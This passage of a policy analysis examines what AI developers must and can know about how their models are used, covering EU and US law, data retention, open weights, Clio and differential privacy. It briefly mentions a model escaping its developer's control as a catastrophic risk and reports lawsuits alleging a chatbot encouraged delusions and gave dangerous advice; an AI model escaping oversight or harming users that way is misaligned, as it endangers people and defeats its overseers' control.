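The EU has gone further than the UK in regulating developers directly. Its AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act doesn't directly protect the UK bank's customers, but a developer that sells one model in both places will probably prepare one set of documents and tests.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source ones. A developer must keep technical documentation of the model's training and testing, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations, including the model's intended tasks and acceptable-use policy. The remaining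 duties are to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of the training content.

Article 53's information rule resembles the FCA's requirement that manufacturers inform distributors, but it only requires developers to inform the companies that build on their models. It does not require the builder of a debt-help assistant to tell the developer how its customers are doing, or the developer to ask. A developer could comply by providing accurate documentation that never mentioned household debt.

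Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". Such risks come from the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely through the supply chain. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and protect it against cyberattack. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

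The duty to mitigate risks from use is the nearest thing in the Act to an outcome duty for model developers. It covers what happens in the world, including in products that other companies build, and it sets no fixed list of adequate measures. It is still a duty of effort, since a developer does not breach it merely because some risk remains. It also concerns only very large-scale harm. The customer's council tax debt would be far too small to count, although someone might argue that bad financial advice to millions of people is a systemic risk.

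The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires developers to consider four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but a developer that concentrated on the named ones would have little reason to study how its model ranks debts.

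Signatories to the Code commit to post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model after release to check whether its systemic risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, setting up channels for reporting problems, watching public forums and social media for patterns of use, and studying inputs and outputs with techniques that protect privacy. A developer that builds its own products on the model must monitor the model within them. It has more choice over how to gather information about the model's use in other companies' products.

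Its commitments on incidents work in a similar way. To find serious incidents, a developer should consider sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It should also make it easy for the companies that build on its model, and for users, to report incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Serious incident | First report to the AI Office |
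|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Within 5 days |
| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Within 15 days |

The time limit starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer that never hears of an incident cannot miss the deadline. It could still be in difficulty if it has not seriously tried to find incidents, much as the FCA expects a manufacturer without customer data to make reasonable efforts to get some. The list of harms again leaves out the debt-help customer's loss, which was financial.

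The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that has not signed the Code must still comply with the Act and show by other means how it does so.

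The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the rules start in August 2028. Articles 53 and 55 keep their original dates, but the delay still affects model developers. Companies that build high-risk systems will have to monitor them in use, and some of that information could have reached the model developer earlier without the delay.

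### Compensation for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives people a right to compensation when a defective product harms them, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It requires no monitoring or reporting. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have to write it into their own law by then.

The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also covers intangible components, and a model built into an app is very probably one, although courts have yet to rule on this. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim against the makers of both the component and the product. Either may have to pay the full amount and then try to recover a share from the other. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developer supplies it outside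 a commercial activity.

Suppose a company in France builds a medicines assistant on a general-purpose model, and the assistant tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. The patient could sue the company and, if the model was defective, the model's developer, even if the developer didn't know the assistant existed. The developer has a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the assistant's design or from instructions the company gave the developer. To use that defence, the developer would want to know how the company had set up the model, what the system prompt contained, and which version was running.

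Normally the patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But if the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely to exist.

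These rules give developers reasons both to keep records and not to. A developer has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so one that stores little has less to hand over, including evidence that might help the patient. But it also has less evidence to show that the assistant's design was at fault. A developer confident in its model would probably prefer to have the records.

The directive does not oblige the developer to find out about injuries; the developer learns of them when patients file claims. The developer is more likely to hear about an overdose this way than about bad debt advice, because a person in hospital is more likely to ask what went wrong.

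The debt-help customer could not use the directive anyway, because it does not apply in the UK, where older rules on defective products leave it unclear whether stand-alone software is covered. Even in the EU, the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a customer in Paris could not use it to claim for bailiffs' fees that resulted from a chatbot's advice. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

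### US state laws

US states have mostly regulated how developers handle catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

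These duties concern much larger harms than those in the Consumer Duty. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve specific dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, so unpaid council tax bills would not count, however many there were.

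New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The payments news site The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports that the state has opened registration and can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban, which would have been closer to an outcome duty, at least for catastrophes.

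Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in January 2027, has similar requirements. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits could give the public more reason to trust a developer's account of its own conduct. But an audit of whether the developer followed its framework would reveal little about what happened to the customers of a bank that used its model.

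Colorado's 2024 AI law came closest to giving developers a duty about ordinary people's outcomes. It covered systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers had a duty of effort, which was to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. If a developer discovered that its system had probably caused discrimination, or received a credible report of this from a deployer, it had to tell the state attorney general within 90 days.

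That law never took effect. Colorado postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May, replaced it with SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law replaces the general duty of reasonable care, which was a duty about results, with a set of process duties. Developers of the systems it covers must give deployers documentation on matters such as intended uses and known limitations. Deployers must tell people about the technology and explain adverse decisions to them.

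States can also sue developers under consumer protection laws that were not written for AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people considering suicide or violence. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

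These cases are about outcomes, but they concern OpenAI's own consumer product, ChatGPT. OpenAI has accounts for many of its users and can generally see their conversations, subject to its privacy commitments. It may not know what a user did after closing the app, but it knows much more than it would if a bank had built the same model into the bank's own product. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore not settle what a developer must know about products it does not run.

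A private lawsuit in Florida came closer to that question. A mother sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had heavily used Character Technologies' chatbot, Character.AI, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let her pursue a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Google's alleged involvement was also much closer than that of a developer selling a standard model through a cloud platform.

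### Outcomes in other companies' products

None of these laws requires a developer to prove that people had good outcomes from a product that another company built and ran. A developer is usually responsible for consumers' outcomes only when it offers them the service itself. The Product Liability Directive is the main exception, and it applies only after someone has been injured or has lost property or data.

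Article 55 of the AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty before harm occurs. A developer of one of the most capable models must be able to show that it looked for serious harm, including harm in other companies' products, and responded to what it found. It does not have to show that the harm was absent. The FCA makes a similar concession to manufacturers that cannot observe their customers, but the AI Act's version is narrower because its duty covers only systemic risks.

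No duty that currently binds the developer in the debt-help customer's case covers her loss. If the bank wants the developer to answer for such losses, it will have to get that promise by contract, probably through the software firm and the cloud platform. The developer would be unwise to promise a particular result, but it could more safely promise to test the model on debt questions, warn of changes and investigate problems the bank reports.

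## What can a developer see of how its model is used?

A developer that promises to investigate bad answers has to find out about them, either from the bank or from its own records. The contents of those records depend mostly on how the model reaches the user. The same model could answer the question about council tax in the developer's own app, which stores the whole conversation, or on a computer the developer doesn't know about.

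### Three kinds of monitoring data

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and studying evidence about a model's use and effects after release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* divides this evidence into three classes. Model integration and usage information covers which products contain the model and how much each industry uses it. Application usage information, such as conversation logs and user feedback, covers what happens inside a product. Impact and incident information covers effects on people, including near-misses, and can come from incident reports, surveys or economic statistics.

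In the debt-help case, the cloud platform has some integration and usage information because it can count the software firm's requests. The software firm and probably the bank have the application usage information, and the council and the customer have the impact information. If the customer later phones a debt charity, its adviser may be the first person to hear about both the advice and the unpaid bill.

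The paper argues that these classes are most useful when somebody links them, for example by tracing an incident back to the conversation that preceded it. Linking them requires a shared detail, such as a name or an account number. The council's file has her name but not the conversation, which a developer might have logged without her name. The paper recommends that governments lead the linking, partly because companies have little incentive to share what they know.

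### Who holds what on each route

Six routes account for most of the ways a model reaches people, and on most of them the deployer knows more than the developer:

| Route | Who has the prompts and outputs | Who knows the user's identity | Who may learn what happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer, from the account | Developer, if the user mentions it in a later chat |
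| Developer's API | Deployer; developer for a limited time, if at all | Deployer | Deployer, in part |
| Cloud company's platform | Deployer; cloud company for a limited time, if at all | Deployer | Deployer, in part |
| API with zero data retention | Deployer; developer only in exceptional cases | Deployer | Deployer, in part |
| Customer's own machines | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, in part |
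| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, in part |

A developer sees the most through its own app. An account links a user's conversations, so if someone returns a month later to ask about a bailiff's letter, the developer can see how the earlier advice turned out. Users can limit this by deleting chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, deleted Claude chats are removed from the company's back-end storage within 30 days.

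An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send prompts to the model and receive replies. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Anthropic's position is less clear. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions. Its newer *API and data retention* says that the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models.

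If the developer kept the text, it could probably tell that the request came from a bank's debt-help assistant, because the software normally sends the system prompt with each question. It would not usually learn the customer's name unless she typed it. Anthropic has an optional feature called user profiles that lets a business send it information about the business's customers, but a bank might well prefer not to.

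A developer may also keep conversations without studying them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees cannot by default read the text the company keeps from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access in certain cases, for example when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These are good protections for the bank's customers, but they also mean that most conversations will probably be deleted after 30 days without anybody checking whether the advice was right.

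When a business buys Claude through a cloud company, the terms can differ even between two products from the same cloud. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor. Google Cloud sells one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, and on Microsoft Foundry the processor is Anthropic. The software firm behind the debt-help assistant might choose a product for its price or convenience, and that choice could determine how much Anthropic sees.

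Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for what it calls Covered Models, which now include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The rule applies on every platform, but on Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud company, not Anthropic, holds the stored text.

### Zero data retention

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the developer does not store prompts and outputs after returning the reply. OpenAI and Anthropic offer such contracts, with exceptions, to business customers they approve. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and may keep the text of a conversation for up to two years if its systems flag it. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

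These contracts make some kinds of misuse hard to detect. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different prompts, and the pattern appears only when they are examined together. Both companies have designed systems that look for such patterns while leaving the text under the customer's control. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an arrangement that lets a business store its activity data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of that data and send any warnings straight to the business. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

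Anthropic's system looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. Bad debt advice, such as telling somebody to pay their credit card before their council tax, would not trigger a warning. In principle, the same design could check for such advice inside the bank's storage and report only a count to the developer. The bank would have to agree, and somebody would have to write a reliable test for bad advice.

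Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers, including banks, hospitals and law firms. Many, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that required data retention. So a large share of the conversations in which a mistake would do serious harm are probably among those a developer is least likely to keep.

This affects what a developer can infer from its visible share, the fraction of a model's use about which it has usable evidence. A developer that checked a million chats from its own app might find very little bad advice about debt. But not all of those users would be in arrears, and none would be using a product with a bank's name and instructions, so the developer could infer little about the bank's customers.

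### Models that run on other people's machines

A developer can also license its model to a business that runs it on its own machines. The developer then knows who the business is, and it may receive usage counts if the price depends on them. It gets the conversations only if the business sends them.

With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer may not know that a business using it exists. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, state that once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer observe or trace how people use the model. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. Z.AI has commercial reasons to understate the problem, which makes the admission more credible.

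Developers still have some indirect signals, such as the modified models that people publish on sites like Hugging Face. Researchers can sometimes infer which model a modified one came from, and some have proposed a searchable atlas of related models. A developer that tracked modified versions of its model could find out, for instance, that somebody had removed the safeguards. But the software firm behind the debt-help assistant would have no reason to publish its version. Even when a model is listed publicly, the listing shows only that it exists, not the answers people have received from it.

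A watermark is a pattern in generated text that lets software recognise it as a model's output. A fingerprint is a signal that identifies the model itself, such as a distinctive reply to a secret prompt. Both are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in hosted ones, because anyone with the weights can alter them. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, can remove a watermark. Even if both techniques worked perfectly, neither would help much with the debt-help assistant. The developer would need the text of a private chat to detect a watermark. A fingerprint could confirm that the bank was using the model, but not that the model was giving bad advice.

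A developer can also study a similar model that it or another company hosts, which Tse and colleagues suggest as a way to infer how people might be misusing downloaded copies. This could also work quite well for finding the model's mistakes. If the hosted version puts credit card debts before council tax, unmodified copies with the same instructions probably will too. The method is much less useful for estimating how often harm occurs, because the people and products differ, and someone planning a crime has good reason to prefer a copy that nobody monitors.

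Tse and colleagues accept that these techniques can reveal types of misuse but don't close the gap in what the developer sees. The developer also has less power to correct what it finds with an open-weight model. It can update a hosted model for everyone at once, but an improved open-weight model helps only the people who choose to install it, and nobody can recall the old copies.

One partial remedy is to delay releasing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026 because of concerns about misuse. It first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer that hosts its model for a few months before releasing the weights can look for common errors while it still has logs and can still fix those errors.

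### What complete logs leave out

Even if the developer had every prompt and reply from the debt-help assistant, it would not see what happened to a reply after it left the model, and several things can happen to it.

The bank might have an employee check each draft before the customer sees it. If the employee corrected a draft by moving council tax to the top of the list, the developer's log would still contain the bad advice, though no customer received it. If the employee shortened a good draft and got the order wrong, the customer would lose money because of a mistake that isn't in the log. The developer could learn about these edits only if the bank sent them back.

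The bank's other software can also change the result. A filter might replace the reply with a link to a debt charity, or the app might put a large "Pay now" button for the credit card directly beneath a balanced answer. In the second case, a reviewer reading the log would probably approve the answer without knowing about the button.

The log also omits what the customer decides to do, unless she later tells the assistant. Even if she returned with a letter from the council, the developer might be unable to link the two conversations, because the software firm could have sent them as separate requests with no common identifier.

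By the time the bailiffs visit, a developer that keeps logs for 30 days would probably have deleted the conversation, and it might also have replaced the model. Even if the bank then reported the case, the developer couldn't investigate without the bank's copy of the conversation and a record of which version of the model produced it.

Longer retention would help with this last problem, but it would mean storing more sensitive information about people in debt. The developer would still need information from the deployer about the edits, the button and the customer's own decisions.

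### What developers disclose

The public sees even less than developers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall may reflect a harder test, since the researchers replaced or changed 91 of the indicators and made several stricter.

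Three parts of the index bear on what happens after release. These are the average scores, with those of five developers:

| Developer | Usage data | Impact | Post-deployment monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

A low score means a company publishes little, though it may still know a great deal. Google scored zero on usage data, but it runs consumer products on its own models and must have extensive records of their use.

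The index can award a point to a developer that lacks the relevant information if the developer says so and names whoever has it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, both told the researchers that they lacked important information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. Writer's perfect score on usage data therefore partly reflects its openness about what it cannot see. This seems a reasonable way to measure transparency, but a regulator should not treat the score as evidence that Writer monitors its customers' customers.

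The indicators contain little about outcomes. Those on impact mostly concern which products, companies and governments use the model. One calls for an assessment of the model's benefits, but none covers how often the model's users came to harm. The indicators on post-deployment monitoring cover matters such as rewards for finding flaws, procedures for reporting security incidents and misuse, and ways for users to send feedback. A developer could score 100% in all three areas without knowing what happened to any debt-help customer.

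Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. They singled out Anthropic as a leader in disclosing usage data, partly because it had published findings from one million conversations. Those conversations came from consumers, so they could not show how the model performed in a bank's debt-help assistant.

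## How far can usage data be studied without breaching privacy?

Anthropic could study those million conversations because they came from its own consumer app, where it decides how to use the data, within the law and its privacy policy. With a bank's debt-help assistant, the bank decides, so a developer that wants to study the conversations needs the bank's agreement and a method that doesn't expose the customers.

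### What the law lets a developer do

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart divide companies that handle personal data into controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor must follow the controller's documented instructions. In the debt-help case, the bank is the controller, and the software firm and the developer that supplies its model are normally the bank's processors.

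Suppose the developer searches the assistant's stored chats for bad advice to train a better model. The bank never asked for that, so the developer is acting for its own purpose, and the law treats it as a controller for that use. It would need its own legal basis for using the chats, and it would very probably have broken its contract.

Controllers are also bound by purpose limitation, which bars them from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. Both laws are more lenient towards research and statistics if there are safeguards, which helps a developer study its own app. This leniency helps a processor much less, because the controller still decides whether to start a new study.

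Data minimisation means using only the data that the purpose requires. Counting the replies that ranked a credit card above council tax doesn't require names or account numbers. A developer also shouldn't keep whole conversations for years in case they become useful.

Stricter rules cover sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Debt is not on the list, but people in arrears often explain why they fell behind, and a message that mentions depression contains health data. Anyone who analyses it needs an additional legal ground, such as explicit consent. The developer can't tell which chats contain such details until its software has processed them.

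Neither law applies to anonymous information, which nobody could reasonably use to identify a person. The developer could keep a figure such as "40 bad replies in 10,000 chats" indefinitely. But producing the figure means processing the chats, so the developer needs permission first.

The simplest lawful arrangement is probably for the bank to instruct the developer, through the software firm, to check the chats as part of the bank's monitoring under the Consumer Duty. The developer would report to the bank, which could let the developer keep the anonymous totals. The bank could instead share the chats with the developer as a second controller, but the bank would need a legal basis for sharing them and would have to tell its customers.

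English banks also owe their customers a duty of confidentiality, which the Court of Appeal set out in the 1924 case of *Tournier*. A bank may reveal a customer's affairs if the law compels disclosure, if the bank has a duty to the public to disclose, if its own interests require it, or if the customer agrees. A developer's wish for better test data doesn't obviously fit any of the first three. Unlike the GDPR, the duty protects companies as well as people.

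The developer's contracts add further limits. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company does not train its models on business customers' data by default, including data sent through its API. But its enterprise privacy terms, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Automated Content Classification of Business Data*, allow it to run business data through automated classifiers "to better understand how our services are used". It keeps the resulting labels, which do not contain the data itself.

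OpenAI also publishes statistics about business use. *Enterprise signals* reports that, as of June 2026, OpenAI's agent Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT for business users. Such figures measure how much work businesses give the models. A bank might be content for OpenAI to label a chat "personal finance" but less happy with "wrong advice to a customer in arrears", because that label could later become evidence against the bank.

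### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

Litigants may seek any record a developer keeps, even in a case unrelated to its users' welfare. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained models on the newspaper's articles without proper compensation. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. Her order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (Wang, 2025), applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025) notes that the order covered temporary chats and API responses.

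OpenAI argued in its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025), that the order to preserve user data forced it to abandon its commitment to let users control whether it kept their conversations. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright.

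The two sides later agreed to end the obligation from 26 September 2025, in a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that this requirement did not cover data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

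For four and a half months, OpenAI could not delete data as it had promised. A developer that stored debt-help chats to prove its compliance would run a similar risk with the private information of people in arrears, which gives some support to the argument that outcome duties encourage surveillance. It could reduce the risk by keeping only the results of its analysis and deleting the chats on schedule, but then nobody could recheck the results if a regulator doubted them.

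### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in how people use Claude without anyone having to read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, leaving out private details. If the customer in arrears had used Anthropic's own app, one answer might be "asks which household bill to pay first".
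2. A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.
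6. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify one person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people. When they checked a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. To test accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

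For safety investigations, Anthropic uses Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and includes some API traffic. Authorised staff can then trace a result to an account. They found a network of automated accounts producing spam this way, and learned that their misuse detectors often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The same software can therefore produce anonymous statistics or identify individuals, depending on its settings and who has access.

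If the assistant wrongly told several thousand people to pay their credit cards first, Clio might show only a harmless-looking group called "help with overdue bills". Clio groups conversations by the answers to the analyst's question, so the error would appear only if the analyst had asked about it. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, is not useful for finding rare behaviour, and does not show what people did after the conversation.

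Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026, the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains. The groups received only summarised results. The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring Claude such work when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money.

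Conversations in which bad advice could do real damage are thus common enough to study, but judging the advice is harder. Anthropic warns the researchers in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that the published accuracy figures apply to topics, not to judgements about how the model behaved. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic strongly advises against using the groups to measure how often a harm occurs, and recommends a classifier with fixed categories instead.

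A badly worded question is also hard to detect when nobody can read the chats. The researchers could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had distorted them.

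The privacy evidence is mixed. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published results, and the team could not. But *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and found that layered protections of this kind can leak private facts about a targeted person. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but far too difficult for what it would gain. Annamalai and colleagues reply that only a formal guarantee of privacy would be enough.

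### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, guarantees that anyone who sees a result learns very little about whether the data included a particular person. The developer achieves this by adding random noise to the result.

Take two sets of data, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes an extra person. A randomised method M is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results E:

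Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E]

With ε = 1, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Many systems add a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side to allow for rare cases in which the limit fails.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the number of people who received bad advice about debt. Each person can change the count by at most one, so the developer can add noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical, sharply peaked curve) with a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 1, the noise has a 95% chance of falling between −3 and +3. A true count of 10,000 would usually be published as a number between 9,997 and 10,003, which makes no practical difference. A true count of 3 could easily be published as 1 or 5, and a reader could not be confident that it was above zero.

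More noise is needed when one person can affect the result more. If each customer could add up to 20 conversations to a count, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 28. Publishing repeatedly also requires more noise. If a developer published a count every week for a year, and the same people could appear each time, it might divide its ε of 1 into 52 equal parts. The noise in each weekly figure would then have a standard deviation of about 74, enough to hide a small rise in bad answers after a model update.

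The protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers a person, a conversation or a single message. A guarantee that covers only single messages gives weaker protection to someone who sent 50 messages about her debts.

### OpenAI's and Google's systems

OpenAI's large 2025 study of ChatGPT use also relied on AI models, rather than people, to classify messages. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, personal information was removed first, and researchers could run approved queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

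Its successor, OpenAI Signals, adds differential privacy. According to OpenAI's data dictionary, the first version drew on 100,000 consumer messages a month and used an ε of 2, protecting individual messages rather than people. One message can count towards up to 21 published breakdowns, and OpenAI sets the noise to cover all of them together. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the sample excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of training. It may therefore underrepresent people who are careful about privacy, perhaps including those with the most embarrassing financial problems.

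OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, extends the series to September 2026 but still covers only accounts that individuals generally manage. Signals sorts messages into broad topics such as "writing" and "practical guidance", so a developer could learn from it that more people were asking for advice, but not whether the advice was good.

Google has published several systems with formal privacy guarantees. *Urania* (2025) was the first differentially private method for summarising conversations. It groups similar conversations and extracts keywords that many of them share, adding noise along the way. Google's latest version, *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, October 2026), no longer groups conversations by numerical similarity. Instead, a model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts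 and discards keywords that fall below a threshold. A model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords, sorts the summaries into them, and repeats the process for subtopics.

In tests by Cohen and colleagues, Calliope produced better topics than Urania overall, especially when the privacy setting was strict. But if the setting is strict enough to discard every keyword, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. It might suggest "managing household debt" for a bank's assistant even if no customer had mentioned debt. Anyone using such a list as evidence would need to see the noisy counts as well as the topic names.

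### Why rare harms suffer most

Minimum group sizes hide rare harms far more than common ones. If a system reports only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, a harm that occurs once in every 100,000 conversations will appear only after about 100 million. A sample of 250,000, like those in Anthropic's pilot, would contain two or three cases. A bank whose assistant handled 500,000 conversations a year would have five cases a year and would take 200 years to reach the minimum. Lowering the minimum to 100 would reduce the wait to 20 years.

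Small groups of people go unreported in the same way. If 1% of the assistant's conversations came from deaf customers, and one in 1,000 of those went badly, the bank would have five bad cases a year in that group too. The groups that firms most need to notice under the Duty are often too small to appear in this kind of report.

A developer would get much better results by asking a narrower question, such as whether the reply put credit card debt ahead of council tax, and publishing a noisy count. With ε = 1 and one conversation per person, a true count of five would usually come out between two and eight, so the noise alone would not hide the problem.

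If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would produce about 500 false alarms a year alongside the five real cases. Staff would normally read the flagged conversations to tell the real cases from the false alarms, but they can't do that in a system where nobody reads conversations.

### Secure hardware, the bank's own systems and volunteers

Other arrangements change who can see the conversations and whom everyone has to trust:

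| Method | What it reveals | To whom | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio-style summaries | Common topics and rough sizes | The developer, and the public if it publishes them | The developer's care with the raw chats; the model's removal of private details |
| Differentially private counts | Totals with noise | The developer, and the public if it publishes them | The developer's care with the raw chats; the classifier |
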